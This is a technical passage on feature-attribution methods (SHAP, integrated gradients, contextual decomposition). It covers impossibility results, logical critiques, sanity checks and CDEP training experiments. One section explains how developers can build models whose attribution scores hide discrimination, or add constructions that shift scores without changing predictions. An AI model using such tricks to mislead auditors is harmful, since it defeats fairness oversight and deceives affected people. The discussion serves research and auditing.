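The theorem applies to any method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that for every model, the scores add up to the model's output minus its baseline output, averaged if there are several baselines. The second, which Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity, concerns models that are a sum of functions that each use one input. Each input's score must equal the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

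There are also two assumptions about the setting. Some baseline values must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near the input, such as "rising" and "falling", by looking only at the scores. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of accepting the first description when it is true, over all models that fit it. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of rejecting the first description when the second is true. The theorem states that

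$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with both at one half. The proof generalises the table. For any behaviour near the input and any score, we can choose a function of that one input that behaves this way and then change it elsewhere until the difference from the baseline equals the score. Two models that behave in opposite ways can therefore have the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to groups of inputs.

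The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that scores are useless for the networks training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the average case for a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. Under their conditions, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction of change more than a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution scores to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks.

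On images, every method performed close to chance, including the gradient, which directly describes how the output responds to small changes. Each test changed a single pixel by up to 10% of its range, which probably has little effect on a convolutional network's output. The image results are therefore weaker evidence than the tabular results against SHAP and integrated gradients in particular.

These scores compare an input with its baseline, and a defender could say they were never meant to describe small changes. In the three networks above, the score of 1 equals the change in output from baseline to input. But with more than one input, the scores can fail even at this comparison, as exclusive-or shows. Small changes matter less for text, because a word is either there or not. Still, many other words could replace it, and a score measured against a padding token need not predict the effect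 of any of them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and we want to know whether it changes by more than 0.01 when the input moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials will detect such a change with a probability above 90%, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change at once, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs.

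### Does the theorem apply to contextual decomposition?

Strictly speaking, CD doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The relevant part and the remainder add up to the logit, but scores for several groups, each calculated in a separate pass, generally don't. CD also violates linearity because its scores depend on how a network carries out a computation. For example, it gives nonzero scores to the inputs of the earlier network that always outputs 0. CD's rules for products in an LSTM also depart from the Shapley value.

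CD also cannot distinguish the three networks above, even though the theorem does not formally cover it. The Shapley rule with the intercept first gives the input a score of 1 in each network. In the third, the input's shares in the two units are 1 and 0.5, and 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 = 1. The revised rules of Singh and colleagues give the same scores, since the only input receives the whole intercept.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay stable across models and rank every pair of inputs. The four-line proof, which also has a version for the proof checker Lean, relies on the fact that equally good models can rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same across these models must therefore contradict one of them or leave the pair unranked. This is a serious problem for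 anyone who wants to learn which inputs matter in the data, but someone explaining one fixed network can give up stability across models.

### Inputs that could not have changed the prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a different criticism, based on logic, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for sets of inputs whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. They keep only the sets that lose this guarantee if any input is removed. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise.

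In one example, the inputs are all 0 or 1, and the output equals $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ are the only minimal set that guarantees this output, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. But if absent inputs take random values, $x_3$ gets a Shapley value of 1/8. This credit comes from coalitions without $x_1$, where adding $x_3 = 1$ makes an output of 1 more likely.

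A relevant input can also have a Shapley value of 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), the output is 1, and the values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ together guarantee it, as do those of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so all three inputs are relevant. However, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for yes-or-no functions of any number of variables, irrelevant inputs can score higher than relevant ones. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant input can have the highest score.

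The problem also occurs without random replacements. If we use a baseline of zero for the input (1, 0, 1), $x_3$ gets a score of one half because adding it first raises the output from 0 to 1, while adding it after $x_1$ leaves the output at 0. $x_2$ is part of the guarantee but gets a score of 0 because its value equals its baseline.

These examples are correct, but they count against Shapley values only if a score should reflect this kind of relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) defends this definition of relevance by pointing to its long history in the logical study of explanation. The definition suits someone who wants to know which facts were enough to settle a decision. But the model does use $x_3$ for other values of $x_1$, and an average over coalitions includes those cases. A nonzero score for $x_3$ is therefore misleading as an account of this prediction alone,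 but reasonable as a measure of average influence when other inputs may be absent.

The critics have since changed their view of what is at fault. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the formula counts coalitions it should exclude. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead blames the way existing methods define the worth of a coalition. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but redefines worth, using voting games as a model. A coalition is worth 1 if its inputs guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise.

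The table compares the original and repaired scores for the two examples, with random replacements in the original version.

| Input | Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | Original | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Repaired | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Original | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Repaired | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The repair also works for exclusive-or. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, fixing one input doesn't guarantee the output but fixing both does, so each input gets a score of one half. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out the general requirements that a score be 0 exactly when an input is irrelevant, and that scores work even when the model's outputs are classes with no numerical order.

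The repaired scores are never negative, so they do not show whether an input counted for or against a class. They are also at least as hard to compute as the original scores, according to *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. Huang and Marques-Silva had already pointed out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete for a type of logical circuit whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute.

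Requiring a guarantee is probably too strict for a language model. Even a clearly positive phrase cannot guarantee that a review is classified as positive if all the other words can be replaced with any others. Nearly every word could then be relevant, and the scores would barely help identify which words mattered most.

### Manipulated scores

A developer could also deliberately design a model to produce misleading scores. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and others (2020) on KernelSHAP, which often runs a model on unrealistic inputs. The attackers built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave harmlessly on unrealistic ones. The scores depend heavily on the unrealistic inputs, so they make the models look fair.

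CD runs the network only on the actual input, so this attack would not work on it directly. But a developer could exploit CD's dependence on the network's internal structure. For example, the earlier network outputs 0 for every input, but when $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, its layer-by-layer Shapley scores are −0.25 for $a$ and 0.25 for $b$. Adding −8 times its output to the logit of another network with the same inputs changes no predictions, but at that input it raises the score of $a$ by 2 and lowers the score of $b$ by 2.

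The revised rules of Singh and colleagues would give that extra network a score of 0, but we can change their scores in another way. Adding 8 before a ReLU and subtracting 8 afterwards has no effect on any sum above −8. Suppose the sum has a relevant part of 3 and a remainder of −1. The rules divide both constants between the parts in proportion to their sizes, so the parts become 1.8 and 0.2. The total is still 2, but the remainder no longer appears to count against the output.

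An attacker can also change the explanation of a prediction by altering the input slightly, without changing the network. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) separates such an explanation into its original and adversarial parts by finding the directions in a hidden layer that matter most for the prediction.

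### Randomised weights

In 2018, Adebayo and others proposed a basic check that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones to see whether the explanation changes. If the explanation barely changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. For example, a heat map that mostly traces the edges of objects could look convincing for both the trained and the randomized network.

Nobody appears to have published a test of how much CD scores change as more of a network's weights are randomized. The human study by Singh and colleagues used partly randomized networks but did not measure this.

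CD would probably pass the weight-randomisation test, because its last step multiplies the relevant part by the output weights, so randomising those weights alone would usually change the scores. But passing would show only that the scores depend on the weights, which is also true of both manipulated scores above.

### Comparing a share with the effect of an intervention

A better check is to intervene and compare the result with the one expected from the score. The choice of intervention matters because each one tests something different.

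Ablation removes an input, usually by replacing it with a baseline value. In the exclusive-or example, ablating $a$ raises the output from 0 to 1. The network-level Shapley value averages such effects over coalitions, so it may differ from any one of them. A CD score reflects these effects even less directly, because CD never runs the network with the input absent.

Activation patching tests how each hidden unit affects the output. The two hidden units have activations of 2 and 1 with both inputs present, and 1 and 0 without $a$. If we run the network with both inputs but replace the first unit's activation with 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. If we instead replace the second unit's activation with 0, the output rises to 2.

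Input $a$ therefore raises the output by 1 through the first unit and lowers it by 2 through the second. CD assigns $a$ contributions of 1 and −1 through these units. The first matches the intervention, but the second is only half the effect because CD divides that unit's activation equally between $a$ and $b$.

Retraining a network without an input shows whether the task needs that input's information, but gives only indirect evidence of what the original network used. We remove the input from all the training examples, train a new network and measure how much less accurate it is than the original. Suppose the task is to compute the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$, and all four combinations of inputs are equally common. If we remove $a$, no network can do better than guessing. But if the data also contained an exact copy of $a$, a new network could use the copy and be just as accurate, even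 though the original network relied on $a$.

Researchers commonly test the faithfulness of scores for language models by deleting the highest-scoring words, or keeping only those words, and measuring the change in the prediction. When Yang and colleagues ran the deletion test, deleting the words ranked highest by Singh and colleagues' rules did little better than deleting random words. This is evidence against using those rules to rank words in the transformer they tested.

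Deletion tests can also miss effects that cancel. In the exclusive-or example, deleting one input changes the output by 1, but deleting both returns it to 0. A test that deleted both at once would therefore show no effect, even though both inputs matter. SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid this problem by comparing predicted and actual outputs for many combinations of missing words.

### Training a network with its own scores

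The best evidence that CD scores reflect what a network relies on comes from using them in training. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are useful*, introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). A user specifies what score a group of inputs should have, for example 0 for a part of an image that the network should ignore. Training then minimises

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{S} \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \big\rVert_1,$$

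where $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the score of group $S$ in example $i$, after a softmax, and $t_{i,S}$ is the target. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since CD works in a forward pass, ordinary training methods can minimise this sum. Penalising gradients instead requires calculating gradients of gradients, which takes more memory.

Rieger and colleagues added misleading cues to training data, trained networks on it, and tested them on data where the cues no longer helped. Lowering a cue's CD score should improve a network's accuracy on such data only if the scores are related to what the network uses.

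In ColorMNIST, each handwritten digit has its own colour in training, and the test images have inverted colours. A single pixel reveals the colour but not the shape, so the researchers penalised the scores of single pixels. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch in a corner indicates the digit during training. The researchers also inserted words into SST film reviews to indicate the sentiment, using two unrelated words in one version, "the" and "a" in another, and "he" and "she" in a third.

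The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The last column shows an earlier method, RRR, which penalises gradients.

| Misleading cue | Ordinary training | CDEP | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of digits | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 |
| Grey patch | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 |
| Unrelated words in reviews | 56.6 | 75.4 | not tested |
| "The" and "a" | 57.8 | 68.2 | not tested |
| "He" and "she" | 64.2 | 78.0 | not tested |

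These gains are large, and the accuracy measurements don't depend on CD being correct. They show that lowering a group's score tends to make a network rely on that group less. The size of an individual score could still be inaccurate, because a penalty can work just by pushing the weights in the right direction. For example, gradient penalties succeeded on the grey patch even though gradients have well-known failures as explanations.

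A score of 0 also does not guarantee that the network ignores the input, as exclusive-or shows. A network could in principle satisfy CDEP's penalty with effects that cancel. On ColorMNIST, accuracy with CDEP reached only 31%, where guessing would give 10%, so CDEP reduced the reliance on colour without removing it. A third method, expected gradients, did no better than guessing.

The results on real images were more modest. Rieger and colleagues used skin photographs in which about half of the harmless cases, and none of the cancerous ones, contain a coloured patch. They used CDEP to penalise reliance on the patches while training the last layers of a VGG-16 network. On test images without patches, the ROC AUC for telling cancerous cases from harmless ones rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the images with patches out of training was simpler and gave 0.88, only slightly worse than CDEP. RRR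 lowered the figure to 0.75, though memory limits restricted how well the researchers could tune it.

They also used CDEP to increase the scores of race and its interactions in a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the share that the network wrongly recommended for imprisonment fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Hiding race from the network reduced the share for black defendants only to 44%. The improvement is less certain than those on digits and reviews because it comes from five training runs, with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points for black defendants.

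*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), a later comparison by other researchers, reports that CDEP raised accuracy from 78.9% to 97.1% on a version of the digits with decoy patches, and from 58.3% to 76.7% on a similar set of clothing images. RRR did better on both, with 98.8% and 89.4%. On ISIC19, a collection of skin photographs, neither method helped on images without patches, where accuracy was 88.4% with ordinary training, 87.9% with CDEP and 88.1% with RRR. The ordinary network may have relied little on the patches, or both penalties may have failed to stop the network from using them. Removing the patches from test images and comparing the outputs would help to distinguish these possibilities.
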